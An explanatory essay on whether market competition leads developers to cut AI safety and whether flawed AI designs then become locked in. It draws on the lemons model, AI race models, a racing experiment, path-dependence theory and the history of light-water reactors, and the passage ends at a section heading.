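# Competition and the lock-in of flawed AI systems: safety, user rights and work

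## The argument and the ideas it rests on

Competition between companies usually gives buyers cheaper and better products. Some economists and researchers of artificial intelligence (AI) argue that it can also push developers towards AI systems that are unsafe, hard to explain, careless of users' rights or built to replace workers, and that these systems then become too entrenched to change. If they are right, AI systems should suit advertising, search and social media, where a single wrong answer does little harm, but be poorly suited to medicine, aviation and other safety-critical sectors, where a failure can kill or seriously injure people.

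The argument runs in six steps.

1. Rival developers win customers by releasing early and charging little. Testing for safety and making a system explainable take time and money.
2. Buyers cannot see how safe or explainable a system is, so they will not pay extra for it.
3. Developers who spend on these qualities lose sales or stop spending, and the standard falls across the market.
4. The design that wins attracts data, skilled people, specialised hardware and investment, and so improves faster than its alternatives.
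5. Users and suppliers build their work around that design until leaving it costs more than putting up with its flaws.
6. Sectors that need safety and explanations either go without useful AI or adopt the flawed system, in which case patients, passengers and others bear the harm.

The argument fails if any step is false. If airlines can tell which system is safe, they will pay for it, and step 3 does not follow. If switching systems is easy, a bad design lasts only until a better one is available.

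### Mateos-Garcia's version

The economist Juan Mateos-Garcia brought most of these ideas together in *The Complex Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay published by Nesta, the British innovation foundation where he then worked. The essay is undated, but in it Mateos-Garcia describes the AI controversies of 2018 as those of the last twelve months, so it dates from around the end of 2018 or the start of 2019, almost four years before ChatGPT.

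Mateos-Garcia starts from information asymmetry, where the seller knows the quality of a product and the buyer does not. Scientists can exaggerate what their systems do. Companies can use an AI system in a field it does not suit, or exploit personal data, and the people they deal with may never find out. Mateos-Garcia expects this to destroy trust, with several possible results. Companies may race to the bottom in safety and respect for user rights. Some markets may abandon AI altogether, for example after a catastrophe. Or companies may bring AI research in-house because they cannot trust suppliers, which would concentrate the industry further.

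The Nesta essay treats lock-in separately, as a problem between generations. AI relied then, as it does now, on deep learning, which uses many-layered neural networks that learn from data instead of following rules written by programmers. Mateos-Garcia called these methods "data-hungry, brittle and opaque". Brittle systems perform well on familiar material but fail in surprising ways on something new, and opaque systems produce outputs that nobody can trace to reasons a person could check. Mateos-Garcia worried that engineers would keep using more data and computing power to mask these faults, and that society would adapt itself to the machines, as in the proposal to redesign cities so that unreliable self-driving cars could cope with them.

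The essay describes a race and a lock-in, but it does not show that the race causes the lock-in. Deep learning may have won because it performed better, and its opacity may have been a side effect that no race produced. The six-step argument needs the stronger claim that rivalry lowers a standard and that the lowered standard then gets locked in. This is the move from step 3 to step 4, where the argument most needs evidence.

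The prediction about sectors is clearest in later work by Mateos-Garcia and Klinger for the OECD, the rich countries' economic policy organisation. They pointed out that advertising and media have plenty of user data for training deep-learning models, while education has much less. In health, decisions carry high stakes, and doctors cannot easily inspect how a deep-learning system reaches its result. If researchers drop the alternatives, such sectors may find no AI that fits their needs. Mateos-Garcia and Klinger also conceded that concentrating on one family of methods might be efficient, since it saves effort that would otherwise be wasted on methods that fail.

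### The market for lemons

Steps 2 and 3 rest on an economic argument from Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970). When buyers of used cars cannot tell a good car from a bad one (a "lemon" in American slang), both sell at the same price, so bad cars tend to drive out good ones.

An invented example shows how this could work with AI. Suppose hospitals want software that reads scans. A safe system costs its vendor 80 to supply and is worth 100 to a hospital. An unsafe one costs 20 and, given the errors it will cause, is worth 40. If hospitals could tell the two apart, both would sell, each at a price between its cost and its worth. If hospitals know only what share of the systems on sale are safe, the most they will pay for any system is the average worth of those on sale.

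| Share of systems that are safe | Most a hospital will pay | What a safe vendor needs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 85 | 80 | Both kinds sell |
| 50% | 70 | 80 | Safe vendors leave |
| 0% | 40 | 80 | Only unsafe systems sell |

In the first row, a safe vendor earns 5 on each sale and an unsafe vendor earns 65. Any safe vendor can therefore earn more by dropping the safety work and keeping the same price. As more vendors do this, the average worth of the systems falls. Once fewer than two-thirds of the systems are safe, hospitals will no longer pay the 80 that a safe vendor needs. The remaining safe vendors then leave, so no safe systems are sold, even though hospitals would have paid 90 for one and a vendor would have supplied it at that price.

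In Akerlof's own example, no cars are sold. Their quality ranges evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality and a buyer values it at one and a half times that, so the sale of any car could benefit both. But at a price of 1, only owners whose cars are worth less than 1 to them will sell. The average quality on offer is then 0.5, which buyers value at 0.75, so they refuse to pay 1. Each time the price falls, owners withdraw the better remaining cars, so at any price the cars on offer are worth, on average, only three-quarters of that price to buyers. This outcome is the abandoned market described in Mateos-Garcia's essay, while the hospital example illustrates the race to the bottom.

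Akerlof also listed institutions that counteract the problem. A guarantee moves the risk to the seller. A brand name lets disappointed customers retaliate by not coming back. Licensing, as with doctors, certifies a minimum level of skill. Medicine and aviation have had strong institutions of this kind for decades, so the lemons problem might do less damage there than in uninspected markets, which would reverse the prediction about sectors.

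Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?*, tested whether people buying AI behave as the model assumes. Each of the 330 participants made 30 decisions, such as whether a hotel review was genuine, and could decide alone or hand the decision to one of ten simulated AI systems. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons, which were right 15% of the time. The good systems were right 90% of the time.

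Participants who saw no information about quality barely learned how many lemons they faced. They overestimated the number when lemons were few and underestimated it when lemons were common. Even when nine of the ten systems were lemons, participants who saw either no quality information or only an accuracy label handed over about a third of their decisions. A third of the lemons also scored well on the label, but it still helped people choose better systems and raised their earnings when three or six of the ten were lemons. With nine lemons, the gain in earnings was too small to distinguish from chance.

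Erlei and colleagues fixed the price and simulated the systems, so no seller could leave the market or lower quality, and the experiment cannot show good systems disappearing. It does suggest another way the market could fail. Akerlof's buyers protect themselves by refusing to pay, but the buyers in this experiment kept using bad systems and took the losses. If real customers do the same, a flawed technology can stay in a sector and do harm instead of collapsing or being withdrawn.

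### Harm outside the sale, and pressure from rivals

Markets can also supply too little safety because of externalities, which are harms or benefits that fall on people outside a transaction and so are left out of its price. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of an AI system that lets its users make intimate images of people without their consent. The victims are neither the developer nor the customer. Better information for customers would not solve this, because a customer may know exactly what the system does and want it for that reason. Labels can help with hidden quality, but an externality usually needs a rule, a tax or legal liability, so that the harm has consequences for whoever causes it.

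Either problem can lead to a race to the bottom, in which each competitor lowers a standard because the others do or may, and all end up with a lower standard than they would choose together. A developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less careful one, as the 2026 safety report also notes. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the result as a collective action problem in which all the companies invest less in safety than they would prefer and keep roughly the same positions in the race.

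Competition may not always work this way. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) cited evidence from other industries that firms in highly competitive markets tend to underinvest in safety when fixed costs are high, each further sale costs little and a product gains value as more people use it. But it found no direct studies of safety investment in the AI market, and it noted that a company can lose its users' trust through a risky release, which may matter more in the long run than a few months' lead. In theory, competition can also raise safety spending. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modelled competing firms that build products on one supplier's language model, and found that these firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, while the supplier may invest too little. Whether rivalry lowered a standard therefore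 has to be established case by case.

### Safety, user rights and work

The argument covers three kinds of quality that a developer might neglect.

Explainability is the degree to which people can be given a true and usable account of why a system produced an output. It matters for safety because people often need an explanation to catch a mistake. For example, a doctor who can see that a program flagged a patient because of a mistyped blood pressure reading can dismiss the flag.

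User rights are the claims of people who use a system or are assessed by it. They cover privacy, consent, explanation, appeal and the ability to leave. These people are often not the customers. Advertisers pay for a free service, and a bank buys the software that decides whether an applicant gets a loan.

Labour augmentation means technology that makes workers more productive or gives them new tasks. Its opposite is automation, which takes over tasks that workers used to do. Most systems do some of both, so the question is how much of each they do.

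One mechanism might drive the problems with safety, user rights and work, because in each case the developer pays for quality and somebody else gets much of the benefit. But it doesn't fit all three equally well. Safety is closest to Akerlof's model, since a hospital wants a safe system and has trouble recognising one. User rights involve both hidden quality and externalities. Hidden quality explains rather little about work, because an employer who buys software to replace clerks usually knows what it is for. The harm to the clerks is an externality. In the Nesta essay, Mateos-Garcia accordingly left work out of the race to the bottom and treated it as a separate problem, the "automator's dilemma". Consumers each choose the cheap or convenient automated service, ignore its effect on workers in that industry, and together end up with more disruptive automation than they would like.

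Bad AI can also lead to lost work. The abstract of Mateos-Garcia's longer essay, *The complex economics of artificial intelligence*, warns that information asymmetries could lead to "unsafe, abusive and mediocre applications". Mediocrity matters for jobs, as Mateos-Garcia explained in 2020 in The Gradient's *The Economics of AI Today*, drawing on a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who have also warned of "the wrong kind of AI". A very productive system displaces some workers but also raises demand for others, by making their tasks more valuable or creating new ones. A mediocre system can be just good enough to displace workers while adding too little to create that demand. Errors, manipulation and hidden defects all make a system more mediocre in this sense, so a market full of lemons could also replace workers for little gain.

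### Racing and lock-in are separate

Lock-in occurs when a technology stays in use because the switching cost is too high, even though a better one exists or could have been developed. The switching cost is the money, time, retraining or risk involved when a user, firm or society moves to another technology. Lock-in often results from increasing returns to adoption, which means that a technology tends to become more attractive as more people use it or more money goes into improving it. Small early advantages can then decide the outcome, which economists call path dependence.

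Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, applied this to deep learning. Many of its key ideas date from the 1950s and 1980s, but they became practical at scale only in the 2010s, partly because graphics chips developed for video games happened to suit them. Success then drew investment in more data and computing infrastructure, which made deep learning more successful still. In this account, luck and feedback are enough to explain that success, even if no developer cut corners.

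The petrol car is a plainer case of lock-in without a race. Klinger and colleagues count it as an inferior design that beat steam and electric alternatives, and its limits became apparent after it dominated. That could happen without anyone lowering a standard. Restaurant hygiene is closer to the reverse case, a poor standard without lock-in, because a kitchen can clean up without replacing its whole technology. Diners cannot see into the kitchen, so a careless restaurant can undercut a clean one, but studies that Erlei and colleagues review found that prominent hygiene grades improved practices and moved customers to better-graded restaurants.

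The difference affects what can be done about a flaw. A rule that binds all rivals, or a label that buyers trust, can stop a race while developers can still choose a design. After lock-in, the same rule may come too late or be very expensive, because an alternative has to exist and somebody has to pay for the switch.

### Four questions for every case

Four questions help to tell these processes apart, whether the technology is a reactor, a programming language or a chatbot.

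1. **Did rivalry lower the standard?** A bad product from a competitive industry is not enough. There should be signs that a firm cut or skipped something because of what its rivals were doing or might do, and that it would probably have done otherwise without them.
2. **Did increasing returns or switching costs then fix the design?** A technology may last simply because it is the best available. Lock-in requires a better alternative, or a credible chance of having developed one, and a cost that kept people from moving to it.
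3. **Did the flaw restrict where the technology could be used, or did people bear the harm?** The prediction about medicine and aviation assumes that a flawed technology stays out of demanding sectors or serves them badly. It may instead spread everywhere and leave patients, passengers or users to pay.
4. **What ended it, if anything did?** Candidates include a regulator, a disaster, a lawsuit, a cheaper alternative and a customer large enough to insist on something better.

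## Models and an experiment on racing and lock-in

Economists have mostly modelled lock-in and racing separately. In the best-known model of lock-in, a technology wins because each new adopter adds to its early lead, and no developer cuts corners. In the race models, developers cut safety to win a prize, and the models leave out what happens to the winning design afterwards. Both kinds of model need little arithmetic, and their results depend heavily on a few assumptions.

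### How a worse technology can win

The economist W. Brian Arthur set out the lock-in model in a working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), and then in the better-known *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In the model, people arrive one at a time to replace worn-out equipment, and each picks whichever of two new technologies offers the higher return at that moment. Both technologies improve with use, so later adopters get better versions, but earlier adopters keep the version they bought.

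Suppose technology A is worth 10 to a new adopter, plus 0.1 for every earlier adopter of A, and technology B is worth 8, plus 0.2 for every earlier adopter of B. The first person compares 10 with 8 and picks A. The second compares 10.1 with 8 and also picks A. Everyone after them does the same, so B never gets the adopters it needs to improve.

| Earlier adopters | A's payoff, if all of them chose A | B's payoff, if all of them had chosen B | What B offers a newcomer when all of them chose A |
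|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| 10 | 11 | 10 | 8 |
| 20 | 12 | 12 | 8 |
| 50 | 15 | 18 | 8 |
| 100 | 20 | 28 | 8 |

If everyone had chosen B, the first 20 adopters would do worse, because they would be using B while it was still crude. The 21st would do equally well, and everyone after that would do better. The total gains would exceed the total losses only with at least 42 adopters. The early adopters are therefore not making a mistake, but their choice is bad for later adopters, who have no way of paying them to choose differently.

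The example also shows that intervening early costs much less. A government that preferred B could pay the first person slightly more than 2 to choose it. The second would need 1.8, because the first person's choice improved B by 0.2. After ten people, B would be worth as much as A, and the policy would have cost about 11 in total. If the government waited until 100 people had chosen A, B would be worth 12 less than A at the start, and the same policy would take 60 payments and cost about 366.

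Here A was bound to win, but chance decides the winner when adopters differ in taste. *Path Dependence*, a survey article by the economic historian Douglas Puffert, reproduces a version of the model in which half the adopters initially get a benefit of 10 from A and 8 from B, and the other half get 8 from A and 10 from B. Each technology's benefit rises by 0.1 with every adopter it gains. At first everyone picks their favourite, so A's lead rises or falls by one at random with each arrival. If A gets more than 20 ahead, its lead outweighs the taste for B, and people who would have preferred B choose A too, so A's lead can only grow from then on.

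One technology or the other always locks in eventually, after about 440 adoptions on average with these numbers. Each has an even chance, and an observer who knew everybody's tastes and every payoff still couldn't predict which would win. Tastes do shift the odds. If B's supporters preferred it by only 1 instead of 2, they would start choosing A sooner, and A would win about two times in three.

Lock-in doesn't happen with every technology. Arthur pointed out that hydroelectric power gets more expensive as it spreads, because builders use the best dam sites first. In such cases, several technologies share the market. They may also share it if technologies eventually stop improving with use.

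### The dispute over QWERTY

In Arthur's model, nobody owns A or B, nobody can wait and nobody looks ahead. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected in 1995 that many people in real markets do look ahead. If B will be better in the long run, the company that owns it can sell it below cost to the first adopters and make the money back from later ones. In the example above, this would take an investment of about 11. Adopters can also talk to each other and adopt B together. On this view, an inferior technology survives only when replacing it would cost more than the improvement is worth, so keeping it is sensible.

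According to the abstract of Arthur's 1989 article, foresight can also make lock-in more likely when people form rational expectations about what others will choose, presumably because they don't want to be left with the losing technology.

Most of the argument has been about the typewriter keyboard. In 1985 the economic historian Paul David argued that QWERTY became the standard largely by accident. Its designers had arranged the keys partly to stop an early machine from jamming. Typing schools then happened to teach eight-finger touch typing on QWERTY first. Offices bought the machines that trained typists knew, and new typists learned the keyboard that offices had. The Dvorak keyboard appeared in the 1930s and did better in some experiments, but few typists ever adopted it.

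Liebowitz and Margolis replied in 1990 that the experiments showing a large advantage for Dvorak were dubious. They cited ergonomic studies that put the advantage at 2% to 6% at most, and argued that retraining typists could never pay for itself. They also thought typewriter makers could have trained typists on other keyboards. But as Puffert points out, they offered no evidence that any maker did so in the years when QWERTY took over, and they did not answer David's account of the typing schools.

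Liebowitz and Margolis went on to distinguish three degrees of path dependence:

- **First degree:** history decides the outcome, but nothing is lost. Which side of the road a country drives on is an example.
- **Second degree:** the outcome is worse than some alternative, but people could not have known that when they chose, or changing now would cost more than it would gain.
- **Third degree:** the outcome is worse, and people could have avoided or corrected it at a cost worth paying, but did not.

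Liebowitz and Margolis counted only the third degree as a market failure, and they claimed that nobody had demonstrated a case of it.

Later evidence supports each side on different points. Donald Norman, an authority on ergonomics, estimated from several studies that QWERTY is about 10% less efficient than Dvorak and other alternatives. Puffert, whose own research on railway gauges supports path dependence, accepts that switching keyboards would still not be worthwhile, which makes QWERTY a second-degree case. Puffert also thinks that Liebowitz and Margolis refuted the suggestion that Betamax, the losing video recorder system, was better for consumers than VHS.

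The strongest evidence of serious waste comes from the small coal wagons that British railways kept using until the middle of the twentieth century. The historian Peter Scott estimated that modern wagons, owned and controlled by the railways, would have cut operating costs by about 56% and given society a return of about 24% a year on the investment. But the collieries owned many of the old wagons, and the law required railways to carry them at set rates or compensate the owners. A railway would also have saved little until most of the old wagons were gone. Change came only after the government nationalised the railways and the mines. This was a third-degree case only if reforming the law earlier would have been worth the trouble, which Scott did not address.

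There is decent evidence that markets can keep an inferior technology for decades, but much less evidence that they do so when a cheap remedy is available. The argument about AI depends only on the first, weaker claim, because its fifth step is that leaving a design eventually costs more than tolerating its flaws (second-degree path dependence).

Replacing the coal wagons, though, was a bad investment for a railway but a good one for the country. The same could be true of replacing a flawed AI system whose errors hurt patients or passengers more than its buyer.

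### Models of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that deliberately lower safety to build the first powerful AI.

1. Each team has a capability, which the model draws at random between 0 and some maximum.
2. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds its AI first.
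4. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. Otherwise there is a disaster.
5. A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 minus its "enmity". With an enmity of 0 it doesn't care who wins, and with an enmity of 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety slightly is more likely to win, and winning matters more to it when enmity is high. But if it would have won anyway, it has only made a disaster more likely. The more teams there are, the less likely a team is to win anyway, so the less this second consideration weighs. The two effects balance when

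safety = maximum capability ÷ (enmity × number of teams),

with a ceiling of 1. The formulas differ when teams know more. Setting the maximum capability at 1 gives these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everybody knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
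| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less enmity between teams always lowers the risk, and more teams usually raise it. Surprisingly, information about capability also raises the risk, because a team that knows it is weak has good reason to cut safety. If every team's capability is public, the leader is careful only when it is well ahead, so a close race becomes very risky. However, extra teams reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more to winning than cutting safety does. In that case only weak teams cut safety, and the winner of a large field is rarely weak.

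The effect of the number of developers depends on other assumptions too. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) assumes that several developers have working products at once, and that the least restrained product determines the risk for everybody. A more careful developer then gives up part of its chance of winning without making anyone safer, so all of them settle on the same level of restraint. How much restraint they can sustain depends entirely on the most reckless of them. Two rivals are generally the worst case. A lone developer would be safer, and with more than two, a slight loosening of restraint is less likely to change who wins, so developers gain less from it. This holds when the prize is small compared with the catastrophe.

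A year later, Polborn co-wrote a paper with the opposite result. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total is split among more firms, more of it goes into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

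In this model, firms in a sufficiently crowded market keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained why in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she works. A firm that drops out would suffer from a catastrophe anyway, so it may as well stay in and hope to win. This could explain why some heads of AI companies warn about the technology while spending billions on it, and why a company might sincerely ask for regulation that also binds its rivals.

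Limiting resources such as computing power can backfire. Extra resources per firm always bring AGI closer. They make it more dangerous in a crowded market, but can make it safer when there are few firms, because firms then have room to work on safety as well as capability. Dziuda therefore suggested limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found that if one firm can convincingly commit to going slower, its rivals should slow down too.

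The models also differ on whether secrecy makes a race safer. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose their speed continuously while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster is possible only when the more advanced firm is ahead of the safety research. Firms that are level with each other can both pause while they are slightly ahead of it, but they race once they are far ahead. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which compares race models, notes that hidden capabilities make this restraint harder to sustain. Armstrong and colleagues found that secrecy was safer, but their teams choose only once, whereas firms that have agreed to pause need to see whether the other is still pausing. Requiring companies to disclose their capabilities could therefore help if it lets them check compliance with an agreement, but could do harm if there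 is no agreement.

Rivalry can speed up AI releases or slow them down. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, found that the advantage of moving first can push firms to release too early, especially when their technologies are similar. But firms may also hold back and let rivals run the risky experiment, in which case too few firms enter the market.

These results come from theory, not from data on what companies do. Most of the models also cover only catastrophes that hit the racers along with everyone else, which gives the racers at least some reason to be careful. A developer whose software misdiagnoses a patient may lose very little, so its incentive to cut safety could be stronger than in these models, even though the harm is far smaller.

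### An experiment on racing

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited 471 people online, and 340 completed the task. Each played a company competing against one other participant, and in every round both chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time.

Safe moved a player forward 1 step, and Unsafe moved them 1.5. The choices also earned points in each round:

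| Choices in the round | First player earns | Second player earns |
|---|---|---|
| Both Safe | 1 | 1 |
| First Safe, second Unsafe | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| Both Unsafe | 2 | 2 |

A race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20% chance of ending it. Whoever had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 each. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The risk was proportional to the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The players could see each other's choices, progress and risk.

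The prize is much larger than the points from the rounds, so the rules reward taking a small risk. In a nine-round race, two players who always choose Safe tie and get 59 points each. If one of them chooses Unsafe once, that player wins the whole prize. Even in the 90% group, that choice carries only a 10% risk of a setback, and it raises the player's expected earnings to about 99 points.

In the 10% group, two players who always choose Unsafe can expect about 61 points each, slightly more than if both always choose Safe. This is not a race to the bottom, because they would choose it even if they decided together. With a 60% maximum they can expect only 27 points each, and with 90% only 7, so in those groups both end up worse off than if they had both always chosen Safe.

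Fernández Domingos and Han registered their hypotheses in advance, and the data supported none of them. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but players in both groups chose Unsafe about 56% of the time. They also expected a participant's general appetite for risk, which they measured with a choice among six gambles, to predict unsafe play, but it did not.

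The researchers added the 10% group later, and players there chose Unsafe more often, 64% of the time. The lower risk may not explain this, because the groups also differed in other ways. About 69% of players in the 10% group came from South Africa, compared with 23% in the 60% group. Once the analysis accounted for nationality, age, sex and risk preference, the difference was no longer distinguishable from chance.

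The findings that gave the paper its title came from an exploratory analysis of 2,888 choices by 338 people, done after the planned tests had failed. The clearest pattern was that players copied their rivals. In the simplest analysis that included the rival's last move, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after a rival had chosen it. But in the type of analysis that the researchers had registered in advance, which gave each pair its own baseline, the estimated effect was less than half as large as in the comparable exploratory analysis and narrowly missed statistical significance.

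The evidence about falling behind is even weaker, and it doesn't show that falling behind drives unsafe development. Players who were behind were more likely to choose Unsafe if both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, but this was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those who were ahead were, if anything, more likely to do it again.

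The experiment also can't show that competition makes people less careful, because every participant had a rival. Testing this would require a comparison group working alone, or groups facing weaker and stronger competition. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas much of the concern about AI is that outsiders will be hurt. Unlike the participants, companies have boards, regulators and reputations, and far more than £2 at stake. The experiment does offer some evidence that people respond to a rival's recklessness with their own, which fits earlier research on repeated games. If companies respond the same way, it would be more important that they can see their rivals being careful.

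### Choosing a path before its harms are known

Governments may have to decide whether to restrict a technology before anyone knows how harmful it is. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) models this problem with two versions of a new technology, A and B. Some industries do better with A and others with B. A fixed number of scientists can work on improving either. Each version may harm outsiders, and the only way to find out is to use it.

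Suppose there is a 40% chance that A is harmful. If half the economy uses it for a while and no harm appears, the chance falls to 25%. If the whole economy uses it without harm, the chance falls to zero. But if a ban stops everyone from using A, the chance stays at 40%, and people don't learn whether the ban was necessary.

Funding research on B gives people an alternative if A proves harmful. Gans found that it can be better to put even more effort into A, the leading version, because further advances can make A worth using despite the harm. Suppose each advance in A adds 10 in benefit and a harmful A does 15 in damage. After one advance, a harmful A does more damage than good, and people should stop using it. After two advances, its benefit is 20, which exceeds the damage.

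This conclusion needs some caution. It adds up benefits and harms that may fall on different people, and A becoming more useful to others does not help the people who are harmed. It also assumes that the harm stays constant as the technology improves, though Gans considers growing harm in an extension of the model. Industries in the model can switch freely between A and B in each period, so lock-in comes only from the weaker version having fallen behind. If switching were also expensive, the case for preserving B would be stronger.

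Gans also found that liability, which makes companies pay for harm after it happens, often works better than bans or other restrictions imposed in advance. A company that may have to pay later has a reason to consider possible harm while it can still choose another path, and it can keep using the technology where the benefits are large enough. But liability works only if victims can show what harmed them, which is harder when the system is opaque, and if the company can afford to pay. It might also fail in the catastrophes that the race models describe, because the victims or the company might not survive.

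Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman argued for slower adoption in 2024. In their model, as Gans describes it, society chooses between an old technology and a new one that may cause damage. Society can learn about the danger without using the new technology, so waiting provides information at little risk. Acemoglu and Lensman also warned that AI may be difficult to scale back once people have adopted it.

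Much of the disagreement is about where evidence of harm comes from. If laboratory tests can find a fault, there is a good case for waiting for the tests. Some faults are too rare for tests to catch, or appear only when many people use a system at once. Finding these requires some real use, but that use can be limited. In Gans's example, use by half the economy was enough to reduce the chance of harm from 40% to 25%, and if harm had appeared, only half the economy would have had to switch.

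## Light-water nuclear reactors

About 85% of the world's nuclear power reactors are light-water reactors, which use ordinary water both to cool the fuel and to sustain the chain reaction. The most common type of light-water reactor was first developed to power American submarines. In *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990), the economist Robin Cowan argued that light water won the civilian market because the US Navy had given it a head start, even though specialists considered other designs better. The case has become a standard example of lock-in, which Gans also uses. There is good evidence that the Navy gave light water a head start, but much less evidence that it was the worse design.

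### How the types of reactor differ

A reactor produces heat by splitting uranium atoms. Each split releases a few neutrons, which can split other atoms. These neutrons start out too fast to do so efficiently, so most reactors contain a moderator, a material that slows them down. A reactor also needs a coolant, a liquid or gas that carries heat out of the core to make steam and drive a turbine.

The choice of moderator affects which fuel a reactor can use. Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that splits easily. Ordinary water absorbs some of the neutrons it slows down, so a light-water reactor needs enriched uranium, which contains several times as much uranium-235. Graphite and heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, absorb fewer neutrons, so reactors that use either as the moderator can run on natural uranium.

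| | Light water | Heavy water | Gas-graphite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderator | Ordinary water | Heavy water | Graphite |
| Coolant | Ordinary water | Heavy water | Carbon dioxide |
| Fuel | Enriched uranium | Usually natural uranium | Natural uranium in early British reactors, slightly enriched in later ones |
| Cost | Cheap water and a small core, but the fuel needs an enrichment plant | No enrichment plant, but heavy water is expensive | A bulky core, but high temperatures turn more of the heat into electricity |
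| If cooling fails | The small core heats up quickly | A separate tank of heavy water around the fuel tubes can absorb some heat | The gas cannot boil, and the mass of graphite heats up slowly |

Operators can stop the chain reaction quickly in all three types, but the radioactive used fuel keeps producing heat. Soft Machines' *Revisiting the UK's nuclear AGR programme*, a history of Britain's reactors, calls this the great weakness of light water. If the water stops flowing, the fuel can melt, as it did at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. The metal around the fuel can also react with hot steam to produce hydrogen, which exploded at Fukushima in Japan in 2011.

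Light water also has a safety advantage. The World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power Reactors* explains that when the water turns to steam, it no longer slows neutrons well, so the chain reaction weakens. In the Soviet reactor at Chernobyl, which had a graphite moderator and water cooling, boiling could strengthen the reaction. Losing coolant can also strengthen the reaction in a heavy-water reactor, at least until the shutdown systems act.

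### How light water got ahead

Cowan started from Arthur's model and added that people often learn how good a technology is only by using it. Cowan compared this to playing a slot machine with several arms, each with different odds. A gambler who does well on one arm may never find out that another pays better. In Cowan's account, light water gained its lead in six steps.

Diesel-electric submarines had to surface often to run their engines and recharge their batteries. A reactor needs no oxygen, so it could power a submarine underwater for months. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the US Navy's project, developed two designs, one cooled by pressurised water and one by liquid sodium. The water-cooled reactor had a small core that suited a submarine, and the military had the enriched uranium to fuel it. According to Cowan, Rickover made the choice before all the studies were complete. The first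 nuclear submarine, the *Nautilus*, went to sea in 1955 with a water-cooled reactor. The sodium-cooled reactor in the *Seawolf* proved less reliable, and the navy settled on water. By the end of 1960 it had launched 13 nuclear ships, with 33 more under construction.

In 1953 President Eisenhower promised to develop peaceful uses of nuclear energy, and adapting the navy's reactor work was the quickest way to build a power station. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, wanted to do more research first but lost the argument. The first civilian plant opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1957. It was far too expensive to compete with other power stations, but it established its builder, Westinghouse, as a supplier of civilian reactors.

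**Support abroad.** The United States subsidised reactors in Europe, but only types it had tested at home. This helped Westinghouse and General Electric, the main American builders of light-water reactors. France had hoped that Euratom, the European nuclear organisation, would spread the French gas-graphite design. European orders for light-water reactors then encouraged American utilities to trust the design, and American orders did the same for the Europeans.

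In 1963 General Electric sold a light-water plant at Oyster Creek, New Jersey, on a "turnkey" contract, which fixed the price and made the builder pay for any overrun. The company promised electricity at 0.4 cents per kilowatt-hour, 60% below the cost the Atomic Energy Commission had quoted a year earlier. Westinghouse soon made similar offers. *Innovation Pathway Study* (Gillespie, Johnson and colleagues, 2016), a history written for the US Department of Energy, counts 14 turnkey plants, on which the two companies lost a great deal of money. The companies stopped offering these contracts in mid-1966, but utilities ordered another 44 plants in the next year and a half and bore the risk of overruns themselves.

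The utilities were buying on very little evidence. In 1968 the largest light-water reactor that had run for at least a year had a capacity of 200 megawatts, while the average reactor ordered that year was planned at 926 megawatts.

**Learning by doing.** A 1982 study that Cowan cites estimated that completing a first plant reduced the cost of future plants by 12%, and completing a second reduced it by another 4%. A company starting with a different design would not have had this advantage.

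**Late rivals.** France and Britain each started a heavy-water prototype in 1967, with capacities of 70 and 92 megawatts. By then American utilities had ordered dozens of much larger light-water plants. Six American utilities later planned gas-cooled reactors but dropped them. Three of the six had also planned light-water plants and cancelled none of those.

The turnkey contracts complicate Liebowitz and Margolis's argument that selling below cost can rescue a better technology, because General Electric and Westinghouse sold below cost when their technology was already ahead. Companies will invest this way in whichever technology they own and expect to sell, so selling below cost can also strengthen a lead that began by chance.

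### Did rivalry lower the standard?

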